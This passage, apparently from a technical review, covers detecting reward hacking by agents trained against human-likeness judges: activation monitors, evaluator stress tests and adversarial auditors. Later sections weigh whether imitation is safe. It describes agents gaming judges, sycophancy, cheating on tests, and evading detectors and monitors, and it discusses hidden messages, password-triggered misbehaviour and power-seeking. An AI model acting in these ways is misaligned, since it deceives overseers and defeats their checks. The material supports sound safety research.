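Other detectors monitor the agent's internal activity. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests one on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on different proportions of exploitative examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, the detector's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, excluding the control models. If an agent writes out its reasoning before replying, developers can monitor that too, though the written reasoning may leave out what led to the reply.

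### Telling exploitation from improvement and novelty

Several of these alarms respond to any change, whether or not it is exploitation. A bot moves away from its starting point both when it stops bumping into walls and when it finds a flaw in the judge. A user simulator also moves away from its starting point when it begins to ask about a subject missing from the judges' training data, which is harmless if real users ask about it too. The table shows how the signals usually differ between exploitation and harmless change.

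| Signal | Honest improvement | Harmless novelty | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | Rises | Rises or falls | Rises |
| Score from a judge with unrelated errors | Rises | Rises or falls | Stays level or falls |
| Fresh discriminator's accuracy | Falls | Changes little | Stays level or rises |
| Distance from the starting agent | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| Disagreement among judges | May grow | Usually grows | Grows unless they share the error |

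The fresh discriminator separates the cases best because it compares the agent with people rather than with earlier versions of the agent. Distance from the starting agent doesn't separate them at all, which limits the outlier test and detectors like those in Polynomaly. Both are more useful for choosing which outputs to examine.

An agent can also improve and then start exploiting the judge within one run, as the three-behaviour agent did. Comparing only the start and end of training would not have shown when developers should have stopped.

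### Rare exploits and human spot checks

Suppose that 1 per cent of episodes are exploitative, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 episodes:

| | Exploitative | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Of the 590 alarms, 95 (16 per cent) are real. If a developer automatically penalised every flagged episode, about five in six penalties would be for ordinary behaviour.

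Catching every exploit would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 17 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. Alternatively, adding a second detector with the same error rates as the first could raise it to 78 per cent if developers acted only when both went off. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but the same harmless new behaviour may well set off both.

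The detector is still useful for choosing which episodes people should review. If they judge all 590 alarms correctly, they will find 95 exploits, compared with about six in 590 episodes chosen at random.

But people should also review some random episodes. A detector built to recognise padding may never flag a new trick, so reviewers who read only flagged episodes could miss it however common it becomes. A random sample also lets developers estimate how common exploitation is. If reviewers examine 300 random episodes and find no exploits, the developers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

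That estimate can soon be out of date. *SimHack* (2026) points out that an agent that rarely exploits its reward at first may discover an exploit and quickly come to rely on it. In the example, the detector flags 5 per cent of episodes when none are exploitative and 5.9 per cent when 1 per cent are. If exploitation spreads to half of all episodes, the detector flags 50 per cent of them, and 95 per cent of those alarms are real. A jump in the alarm rate is therefore much stronger evidence of exploitation than any single alarm, but it appears only after the agent has learned the exploit.

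Spot checks provide outside information that the training record lacks. Moya and colleagues corrected the training using verified labels for some of the replies their judge had passed. This reduced errors and increased correct replies. Developers who do this need to keep other spot checks out of training, for the same reason they need a held-out judge.

Reviewers also need to see many clips together, because a single clip can't show that an agent always does the same thing. If an agent stops at every junction, for example, reviewers could notice this by comparing twenty of its clips with twenty of real players.

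## Detecting exploitation by testing the judge and searching for its errors

Passive monitoring can show that an agent's score no longer reflects its human-likeness, but it often doesn't show why. Developers can learn more by editing an output and scoring it again, training an opponent to search for the judge's errors, or testing a new judge on exploits that fooled earlier ones.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

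If a judge likes a reply because of its bullet points, the score should fall when someone turns the bullets into paragraphs. If it likes what the reply says, the score should fall when the content changes. The Evaluator Stress Test, the main proposal in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, compares the two falls. Its developers built it for evaluators in general and tried it mostly on judges of answer quality. For text, it works as follows:

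1. The judge scores the original output $y$, giving $J(y)$.
2. A program makes five versions with different formatting and the same content, for example by removing headers. Their length stays within 5 per cent of the original.
3. It makes five more versions with the same formatting and different content, by paraphrasing or by extracting the key information.
4. An automatic check discards versions whose meaning has changed too much.
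5. The judge scores the remaining versions, and the average falls in score, $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$, go into

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The test flags an output if $G$ is above 0.6, a threshold that the researchers chose using human-labelled examples.

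An edit passes the meaning check if one model rates the similarity of the two texts above 0.85 out of 1 and another gives a probability above 0.7 that each text implies the other. About 94 per cent of format edits and 92 per cent of content edits passed, and people agreed with the check on 87 per cent of a sample. The false-alarm rate for format edits that failed the check was 18.3 per cent instead of 6.2 per cent.

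The content edits can make $G$ unreliable, though. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning shouldn't change a good judge's score much either, so $G$ can be a ratio of two small, noisy numbers. $G$ can also be misleading when an edit raises the score. In one of the paper's cases, the score fell by 0.31 when the format changed and rose by 0.12 when the content changed. That makes $G$ about 1.6, although the paper gives its maximum as 1. If the score had risen by 0.40 instead, $G$ would have been negative and the test would have missed a clear case of format exploitation. Looking at the two score changes separately is safer.

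### How well the stress test worked

In the language-model experiments, Llama-3 models learned to summarise, follow instructions, handle unsafe requests and answer questions with citations. GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B judged their outputs, and three people labelled each of 1,200 outputs. The researchers combined the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and the other checks whether a model's reasoning supports its answer.

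The best estimates of the detectors' performance are probably the 71.7 per cent precision and 75.2 per cent recall from the paper's comparison of whole methods. The headline figures are higher, at 74.2 and 78.6 per cent, but the paper reports the same two figures for a single condition, in which GPT-4 judged summaries by the smaller model. About 17 per cent of the 1,200 outputs were exploitative, so at the lower rates the detectors would flag roughly 215 outputs, of which about 154 would be exploitative. Without the stress test, the F1 score dropped from 0.734 to 0.694, so most of the performance came from the other two detectors.

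For reinforcement learning in games and simulations, the edits are supposed to alter features such as the simulated physics, to test whether a high reward depends on a bug. The paper reports a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments. These figures don't show how well the stress test works. The paper's first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), had already reported the same precision and recall on the same number of episodes, using six statistical detectors and no perturbations. Two of the six compare the reward with the true objective, a number that nobody has for human-likeness during training.

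Testing reportedly takes only 2.1 per cent of training time for language models and 4.2 per cent for reinforcement learning. Each tested output needs ten extra judgments, so the overhead stays low only if developers test a sample of outputs at intervals. People also have to label about 100 outputs at the start.

### What has to change for human-likeness

A judge of human-likeness should penalize bullet points in a complaint about a late parcel, because hardly anyone complains that way, though a judge of answer quality should arguably ignore them. An edit that preserves meaning can therefore still make a message less human-like. One user in the Turing-RL experiments asked "is it safe to drink the rain" in lower case with no question mark. Adding the capital and the question mark would preserve the meaning, but the judge would be right to lower the score.

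Developers therefore have to ask people whether the edit changes how human the message looks. They can also make the same edit to real users' messages. If the judge's score falls as much for those messages as for the agent's, the fall doesn't show that the agent in particular is exploiting the judge.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes developers state in advance whether each edit should leave the judge's score unchanged or move it in a named direction. In the demonstration, the planning model left length out of the edits that shouldn't affect the score, because the judge's instructions counted depth as a merit. Length needs the same caution when testing judges of human-likeness, since real users tend to write messages of a particular length.

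*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by making the same edit to two replies and checking whether the judge still prefers the same one. Any harm to style then affects both. For human-likeness, the pair could be a person's reply and an agent's. This test fails if the edit removes the evidence the judge needs. For example, if capitalisation distinguished the agent's reply from the person's, putting both into lower case would remove that difference.

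Developers also need to know how much a judge's score varies when the item has not changed. Hassell and colleagues scored unedited items repeatedly, and one judge's verdict changed 4.0 per cent of the time. Reordering its scoring criteria, which should make no difference, changed the verdict 15.9 per cent of the time. Consistency across repeats is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. When another judge had to choose between two answers, its choice changed on fewer than 1 per cent of repeats but on about 15 per cent of harmless edits.

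### A padded message

Suppose a user simulator is supposed to ask for a refund. Before training, it writes "order never came, can i get a refund". Later, it writes "hi, so basically i was just wondering, my order never came, so could i maybe get a refund if that's ok, thank you so much". All the figures in this table are invented.

| Version | Judge's score | Readers who think a person wrote it |
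|---|---|---|
| Padded message | 0.84 | 62% |
| Padding removed | 0.56 | 75% |
| Padding kept, but asking for a soup recipe | 0.81 | 24% |

Removing the padding lowers the judge's score by 0.28, while replacing the refund with soup lowers it by only 0.03. With length in place of format, $G$ is $0.28/0.31$, or 0.90, well above the threshold. Readers, by contrast, slightly prefer the short message and are put off by the soup. The judge seems to reward extra words whether or not they belong in the conversation.

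The result from one message could be due to chance, so developers would repeat the test on many messages, with padding of several lengths. They would also pad some real users' messages. If those scores rise too while readers' opinions of the messages don't improve, the judge overrates length in general.

That establishes a weakness in the judge, but the agent may not have learned to use it. The evidence for exploitation is that messages get longer during training and that removing the padding lowers the score by a growing amount. If the simulator was just as wordy before it was trained with this judge, the judge merely rewards a habit the simulator already had. And if readers preferred the padded version, the simulator might have learned something true about customers.

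### Training an opponent to find the errors

People can test for an exploit such as padding only after they have thought of it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train a model to search for exploits. The judge in their experiments is a reward model that scores answer quality, and it stays frozen while they train two other models.

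The Hacker is a language model that learns to write replies that score highly without being caught. The Auditor is a small network that does the catching. It doesn't read the reply. Its input is the reward model's last internal representation of the reply, and its output $A$ is the probability that the reply is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

$$R + \lambda\log A - \beta\,KL,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and the last term is the usual KL penalty.

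The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring replies may be good replies. Beigi and colleagues separate the two using the training data, in which every prompt has a preferred and a rejected reply. They count a Hacker's reply as a likely exploit if it outscores the preferred reply and its representation lies off the direction from the rejected reply to the preferred one. The Auditor also continues training on up to 1,000 old exploits that are hard for it to detect, much like the judges that keep old attacks in their training data.

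Once this contest is over, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a fresh agent with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. In one test on high-scoring replies, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a reply at the first value keeps 79 per cent of its reward and one at the second keeps 4 per cent.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the fourth column, the researchers retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's replies and did not use the Auditor.

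| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving way to a user who disagrees) | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Reply length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that cheat on their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

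The fourth column shows that the Hacker's discoveries are useful even without the Auditor. Adding the Auditor nearly eliminated the rise in sycophancy, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Cheating on tests was still nearly five times as common as before training.

The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. The paper reports that it misclassified between 4 and 9 per cent of replies of each kind, but that its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.84. Error rates that low imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same replies. The AUROC probably comes from a harder set.

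None of this work concerned human-likeness, and the method would need changes to apply there. It needs the judge's internal representations, so it can't be used on prompted judges that developers can only reach through a company's interface. A human reply could serve as the preferred reply and an agent's as the rejected one, but a perfect imitation would outscore the human reply about half the time, so outscoring it is weak evidence of an exploit. The gate would also raise the rewards of replies flagged by the Auditor, instead of lowering them, if the reward were the logarithm of a probability. Such a reward is never positive, so multiplying it by a small number brings it closer to zero, for example from −0.69 to −0.03.

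### Known exploits as a test set

Developers can keep any exploit they find and try it on the next judge, as *Echo-N1* did with the strange outputs that had fooled its judge. *reWordBench* similarly tests reward models by applying 28 kinds of edit, from typing errors to added quotation marks, to a standard benchmark. In the benchmark's original mathematics questions, every correct answer was in a box and every wrong one came under a heading. Swapping the two layouts could cut accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, so part of the original accuracy had come from recognising the box.

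The collection can also help repair a judge. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On one difficult set of chat questions, this reduced the accuracy it lost to edits from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7, even though the training used only one kind of edit. Its accuracy on the unedited questions also fell, from 70.6 to 66.4 per cent.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, built the collection of deliberate failures closest to this subject. They broke a user simulator in ten ways and checked whether existing measures of simulator quality detected the failures. For example, one version wrote in a contrasting style, another stopped too early, and another approved plainly broken work. Three existing sets of measures, one of them adapted from SWE-Together, each detected five or six of the ten failures, and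 their combined scores were higher for the simulators that accepted broken work. Zhou and colleagues' own measures detected all ten, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they designed those measures after finding these gaps.

It is also easier to detect an average difference between real and altered conversations than to classify each conversation correctly. When the threshold let through only 5 per cent of altered conversations, the proposed measure of persona accepted 68 per cent of real users' conversations and wrongly rejected about a third. The best existing measure accepted 28 per cent.

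A collection of exploits needs ordinary human examples alongside it, because otherwise a judge that gave everything a low score would pass. The *Echo-N1* collection is biased because it came from attacking one judge, so developers should gather exploits of several judges. If they train a new judge on part of the collection, they should hold back whole types of exploit for testing. Holding back a few examples of each type would test only whether the judge recognises types it was trained on.

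### What these methods miss

A perturbation test finds only errors that depend on the features someone thought to vary. In a trial on 450 exploits that don't rely on format, the Evaluator Stress Test caught 12 to 18 per cent of each kind: confident falsehoods, flattering agreement and invented citations. Tracking how well the judge's scores correlate with people's ratings caught about 70 per cent, but that requires having those ratings.

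An opponent may vary things that nobody thought of, but the Auditor can learn from an exploit only after the opponent has found it. A Hacker that stopped early might never have found the Llama agent's trick of citing an invented policy. Developers also can't count on an Auditor to generalise. When tested on detecting cheating on programming tests, it had an AUROC of 0.58 after training only on sycophancy and 0.55 after training only on length, both hardly better than guessing.

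### When the detector becomes a target

Once a detector's output affects the reward, the agent gains by getting a better score from the detector, whether or not it stops exploiting the judge. The gated reward is itself a fixed judge, made up of the original judge and the detector. An agent whose exploit gets 0.21 from the Auditor keeps 4 per cent of its reward. If it finds a variant that gets 0.90, it keeps 81 per cent, about eighteen times as much.

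Beigi and colleagues argue that the frozen Auditor can withstand this because it trained against a Hacker that tried to evade it. In their runs, true performance kept improving or at least stayed close to the reward. But their settings penalized the Hacker twice as heavily as the later agent for moving away from its starting point. The agent may therefore have been able to reach behavior the Hacker never explored, and a longer run would better test whether the Auditor holds up.

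The stress test's developers tried to evade it by fine-tuning models with a description of the test and telling them to keep exploiting the judge without reacting to the edits. Precision fell from 74.2 to 65.9 per cent, and the false-alarm rate rose from 5.1 to 12.3 per cent. When the models tried to evade the full set of detectors plus a judge prompted to resist manipulation, precision was 78.1 per cent. These models had only a description to work from. An agent that gets the detector's verdict as part of its reward thousands of times could learn much more about what the detector misses.

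Developers can make this harder by keeping some edits out of training. When the researchers ran the stress test with three kinds of edit they had never used to tune it, its F1 score fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. One of the three made formal language casual, which ought to affect a human-likeness judge's score, so developers would need to find their own edits. If they include one detector in the reward, they also need another that is kept out of it, like a held-out judge.

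## What passing the judge shows, and does not show, about safety

The argument for the safety of a human-like agent is that humans rarely cause catastrophes and nobody can tell the agent from a human, so the agent will rarely cause catastrophes either.

In *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. A copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen suggested recording a household of cooperative people at a keyboard, training a model to respond as they do, and then freezing the model. He hoped that many fast copies of it could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

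In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply the argument to human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans with such control would let humanity die out. An agent that gained control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one.

Total variation distance makes the argument precise. $TV$ is also the largest difference between the probabilities that humans and the agent give to any event, so

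$$P_{\text{agent}}(\text{catastrophe}) \le P_{\text{human}}(\text{catastrophe}) + TV.$$

If $TV$ is zero, the conclusion follows. If the best possible judge is right 50.5 per cent of the time, $TV$ is 0.01, and the agent could cause a catastrophe in one episode in 100 even if no human ever would. A real judge's accuracy gives only a lower bound on $TV$, but the argument requires an upper bound, so passing a real judge provides even less assurance.

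### Copying what is easy to copy

Christiano's main objection is that people and machines have different abilities, so a machine usually can't match a person exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as a person does.

No human stacks the blocks slowly, so if the robot always does, a judge can identify it every time. If the robot always fails, the best judge is right only 97.5 per cent of the time, because people sometimes fail too. A reward for being hard to distinguish from humans would therefore teach the robot to fail rather than stack slowly, even though its makers would much prefer slow stacking.

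Cohen replied that this happens when an imitator has too little data or approximates prediction badly, and that a good imitator will learn every human behaviour it is able to learn. But more data wouldn't make this robot faster. Cohen's own proposal is less vulnerable because a computer can type anything a person can. However, a model may be unable to reproduce the thinking behind some of what people type, and their mistakes may then be easier to copy than their successes.

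In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human make imitation easier for the AI. Hugh, a person, and Arthur, an AI, each attempt a task, and Eva, another AI, guesses who produced each result. Arthur is rewarded for passing as Hugh. Hugh always completes the task but tries to pass as Arthur, so if the task were stacking blocks, he would stack them slowly. If Eva can recognise a catastrophe, it can treat one as evidence that Arthur was responsible, because Hugh would hardly ever cause one. Arthur would then lose reward for causing catastrophes.

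This scheme adds a helpful human to the retraining loop, and it works only if Eva, the judge, stays roughly as capable as Arthur, the agent. Christiano notes that experiments with generative adversarial networks had already shown the need for rough parity between generator and discriminator. Cohen doubted that the scheme was any better than plain imitation. He also objected that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world and shut Eva off, but he withdrew this objection for current networks, in which the agent does not represent the fact that Eva's verdicts depend on the state of the world.

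Christiano considers another fallback, which is to maximise a rater's score for how well the agent reproduces the intended behaviour. A human-likeness judge supplies such a score, but an agent that maximises it is no longer simply a copycat and can learn to exploit the judge. Cohen and Hutter limit their argument to models that learn to predict human actions, and contrast these with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous. Turing-RL's simulator learns first by prediction and then by reinforcement, so their argument covers only the first stage.

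### Rare failures

Suppose a judge recognises every failure it comes across. If the agent fails with probability $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

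| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

A bound of 1 in 1,000 may be enough for a game character, but it is far too weak for an agent that could cause a disaster.

Measuring how often a judge can spot the agent is a much less efficient way to get the same assurance. To show that $TV$ is below one in a million, developers would have to measure the judge's accuracy to within 0.00005 percentage points. That would take nearly four trillion judgments from the best possible judge.

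The trials also have to resemble the agent's actual use. An agent that misbehaves only when a user mentions a password can pass any number of tests that never mention one.

### Failures that the judge cannot recognise

A judge that is more capable than the agent can still miss something important. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that the agent may have worked something out while producing its answer, and the judge has only the answer.

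In one of the post's examples, an agent has to supply part of a correct solution to a Sudoku puzzle. It solves the whole puzzle and submits a few of the numbers. The judge can solve Sudoku too, but its solutions mostly differ from the agent's, so it can't tell whether those numbers belong to a complete solution.

Another example is an agent that makes pictures of cats, some of which contain hidden messages. If the judge can't detect the messages, it scores pictures with and without them the same, so the reward gives the agent no reason to leave the messages out.

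The post also uses a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. Suppose honest agents output random 256-bit strings, while a dishonest one outputs the 256-bit result of applying the function to a secret 100-bit number. The dishonest agent can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings, so $TV$ is almost exactly 1. A judge with unlimited computing power could try every secret number and would almost always be right. As far as anyone knows, a practical judge could do no better than guess. The safety argument needs a low $TV$, but this agent would fool every available judge even though its $TV$ is close to 1.

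The post suggests giving the judge access to the agent's thinking as well as its answer, but the judge would then need to understand how the agent works. A comment below the post adds that the agent in the Sudoku example could prove its answer was good by showing the full solution. There is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message, although anyone who finds one can easily prove it is there. Most claims that an agent's behaviour is harmless also lack a short proof.

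### Different plans behind the same behaviour

Even if a judge could detect every difference in behaviour, an agent that passed it might have different reasons from a human's for behaving as it does. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger points out that people plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well will probably learn to plan too. It won't learn exactly the human planning process, and the one it does learn might be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a limited way ahead, while the model learns to plan in a similar way with no time limit. Such a planner would be more likely to seek things useful for almost any goal, such as resources or control over people who might interfere.

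Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. He acknowledged that the errors might be harmless and that developers could choose models less likely to plan.

In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argued that recordings of people contain no attempts to take over the world, so an explanation of human behaviour that predicts such attempts would quickly lose out to one that doesn't. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he wasn't sure that neural networks learn this way. He thought they might learn to plan suddenly and learn the human limits on planning only later, with a dangerous period in between.

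Cohen's reply works when the competing explanations predict different actions in the recordings. If a human-like planner gives each recorded action twice the probability that an unlimited planner does, 20 actions multiply the odds in its favour by about a million. But the two planners may act identically in situations that offer no chance of gaining power, and no amount of data from those situations will distinguish them. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model would be oddly cumbersome if it predicted ordinary human behaviour in most situations and perfectly optimised behaviour in a few. That is a reason to expect the human-like explanation to end up more plausible, but a judge given only ordinary situations can't be used to check whether it did.

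They also discuss a model with a part that has its own goals and imitates people only during training, to keep training from changing those goals. They argue that this part would have no reason to represent a world that lasts beyond the current prediction. Its only useful job during training would be the trivial one of approving the imitation, so training would tend to repurpose it or replace it with something simpler.

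This last point is weaker for an agent that learns from a judge's score. When a model learns to predict human actions, almost every example changes it at least slightly. But in GRPO, a group of attempts that all get the same score produces no change. An agent that always satisfied the judge could keep a useless part indefinitely, unless something else in training removed it.

### Human conduct with more than human power

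The premise that humans rarely cause catastrophes comes from experience of people with ordinary abilities. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter, Matthew, objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. He says there is no data on how people would behave if they could. He would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people were willing to acquire 10 trillion dollars without broad consent.

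Another commenter replied that people get less and less benefit from extra wealth and usually gain power gradually, so a good imitation would have little interest in seizing control. Matthew agreed that imitation is probably safe, but mainly because he doesn't expect imitators to be very powerful. If he is right, the main reason to expect safety is that the agent's power is limited, and a judge's verdict adds little to that case.

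Cohen's proposal, however, depends on running many fast copies of the imitators to give them an advantage over people. Suppose a person in a certain job would cause a disaster once in 10 million years of work. With 100,000 copies running at 50 times human speed, the imitators would do 5 million years of work each year. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 39 per cent. But identical copies wouldn't fail independently, because a situation that caused one to fail could cause thousands to fail at once.

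A perfect imitation of people would also include their faults. People lie, for instance, and a human-likeness judge has no basis for penalising an agent that lies as often as they do. Commenters on Cohen's proposal worried that people, and therefore imitations of them, might not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. In response, Cohen suggested imitating happy people who sincerely try to follow instructions. He also argued that moderate errors would do little harm, because a model would have to be extremely inaccurate to portray people as indifferent to human life. Both points are sensible, but they depend on whom developers choose to imitate, and a judge of human-likeness alone can't make that choice.

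Another problem, raised by a commenter, is that an imitation accurate enough to be safe would need more data and computing power than a dangerous AI, partly because it would have to reproduce irrelevant human quirks. Cohen thought the two would be about equally difficult to build, since an AI that takes over the world has to predict how people would resist it.

### Asking the person when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that uses no judge. The imitator acts alongside the person it imitates, called the demonstrator. When it is unsure what the demonstrator would do, it leaves the decision to them.

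The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities after each of the demonstrator's choices. It then ranks the models from most to least probable. It keeps a model on its shortlist if the model's probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for that model and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number chosen by the developers. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives:

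$$P(\text{imitator does } a) = \min_{\text{shortlisted models } m} P_m(a).$$

These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the probability left over.

Suppose the shortlist contains two models of a player at a junction. One gives a 50 per cent chance of stopping, 40 per cent of running on and 10 per cent of bumping into the wall. The other gives 60, 40 and 0 per cent. The imitator stops 50 per cent of the time, runs on 40 per cent of the time and asks the player the remaining 10 per cent of the time. It never bumps into the wall on its own initiative, because one of the models gives that a probability of zero.

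The researchers prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often, and that something very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. Their proof needs several assumptions:

- The true model of the demonstrator is on the imitator's original list.
- The developers set $\alpha$ below $w$, the probability that the imitator gives the true model at the start. In practice, $\alpha$ should be a few orders of magnitude lower, although the developers don't know $w$.
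- The surroundings and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.
- The demonstrator is always available to answer.

Let $q$ be the probability that some bad event would happen within $t$ steps if the demonstrator made every choice. With $|\mathcal A|$ possible actions, the probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge, while the true model stays on the shortlist, is at most

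$$\frac{t^2 s}{27\left[\log u - \log\log(1+u)\right]^3}, \qquad u = \left(\frac{t^2 s}{27q}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The chance that the true model ever drops off the shortlist is at most $\alpha/w$, and bounding the total risk requires adding this term.

The bound approaches zero as $q$ does. Low $TV$ gives no such protection, because it permits a small amount of behaviour that no human would show. However, the bound shrinks extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues test the imitator in a fictional travel agency, where it recommends restaurants to three clients. It has about half a million models to choose from and 17 possible actions, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. If the models start out equally probable, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$. The bound is then below 1, and therefore informative, only if $q$ is less than about $e^{-6\times10^{16}}$.

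The imitator did far better than its guarantee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client quit. It was also cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, it assigned a particular recommendation a probability of 11 per cent when the true figure was 22 per cent, because one shortlisted model still assigned the lower figure.

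The proof shows that this kind of imitation is possible in a world that never resets, where a single mistake can have lasting consequences, but it doesn't give developers a usable estimate of risk. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings no model on the list will match the demonstrator exactly. Developers could approximate the method by training several imitators and asking a person whenever they disagree. As with an ensemble of judges, this fails when all the imitators make the same mistake, because they then agree and nobody is asked.

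### Do people want agents that sound human?

Even a safe imitation of a person may not be what users of an assistant want. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a text sounds with a score called HumT:

$$\text{HumT}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{"He said } x\text{"}) + P(\text{"She said } x\text{"})}{P(\text{"It said } x\text{"})}.$$

The score is calculated from probabilities supplied by the language model GPT-2. It is positive for "Hello!" and negative for computer code. The score measures tone and is a weak indicator of where a text came from. People's answers scored higher than chatbots' answers to the same prompts, but chatbots' answers generally scored higher than ordinary web pages, even though people had written many of those pages.

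In five collections of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the preferred answers sounded less human on average. The largest difference, in PRISM, was only about 4 per cent. For greetings in PRISM, the preferred answers sounded slightly more human, but that difference was not statistically significant. The users whom Turing-RL learned to imitate in chat also came from PRISM. They seem to prefer assistants that sound less human, so a reward that suits a simulator of these users could be wrong for the assistant they are talking to.

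These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tone, because the less human-sounding answer may also have been more informative. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human and asked people to compare its answers with the original model's. People preferred the new version for 40 per cent of prompts and the original for 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a less human tone doesn't make people like answers much less, but it is weak evidence that they dislike a human tone.

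Some annotators objected to an AI that apologised or pretended to care. In one of the collections, a user asked for a chatbot's age and received two answers. One chatbot said it was 30 years old, and the other said it was an AI without a physical form. The user preferred the second answer, but a human-likeness judge would presumably prefer the first, because an assistant can't answer that question honestly and still pass for a person.

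### Impersonation

A user simulator has to sound human to be useful, but the same ability could enable fraud. Wang and colleagues' simulator can imitate a particular person from as few as two earlier conversations. Someone could use such a model to send messages in another person's name. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier warnings that simulating people with language models increases the potential for deception and manipulation.

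A better judge makes this problem worse, because an agent trained against it has to imitate the person more closely. If $TV$ reached zero, no filter could pick out the forged messages from their text alone. The recipient would need other evidence of who sent them, such as a digital signature or a phone call.
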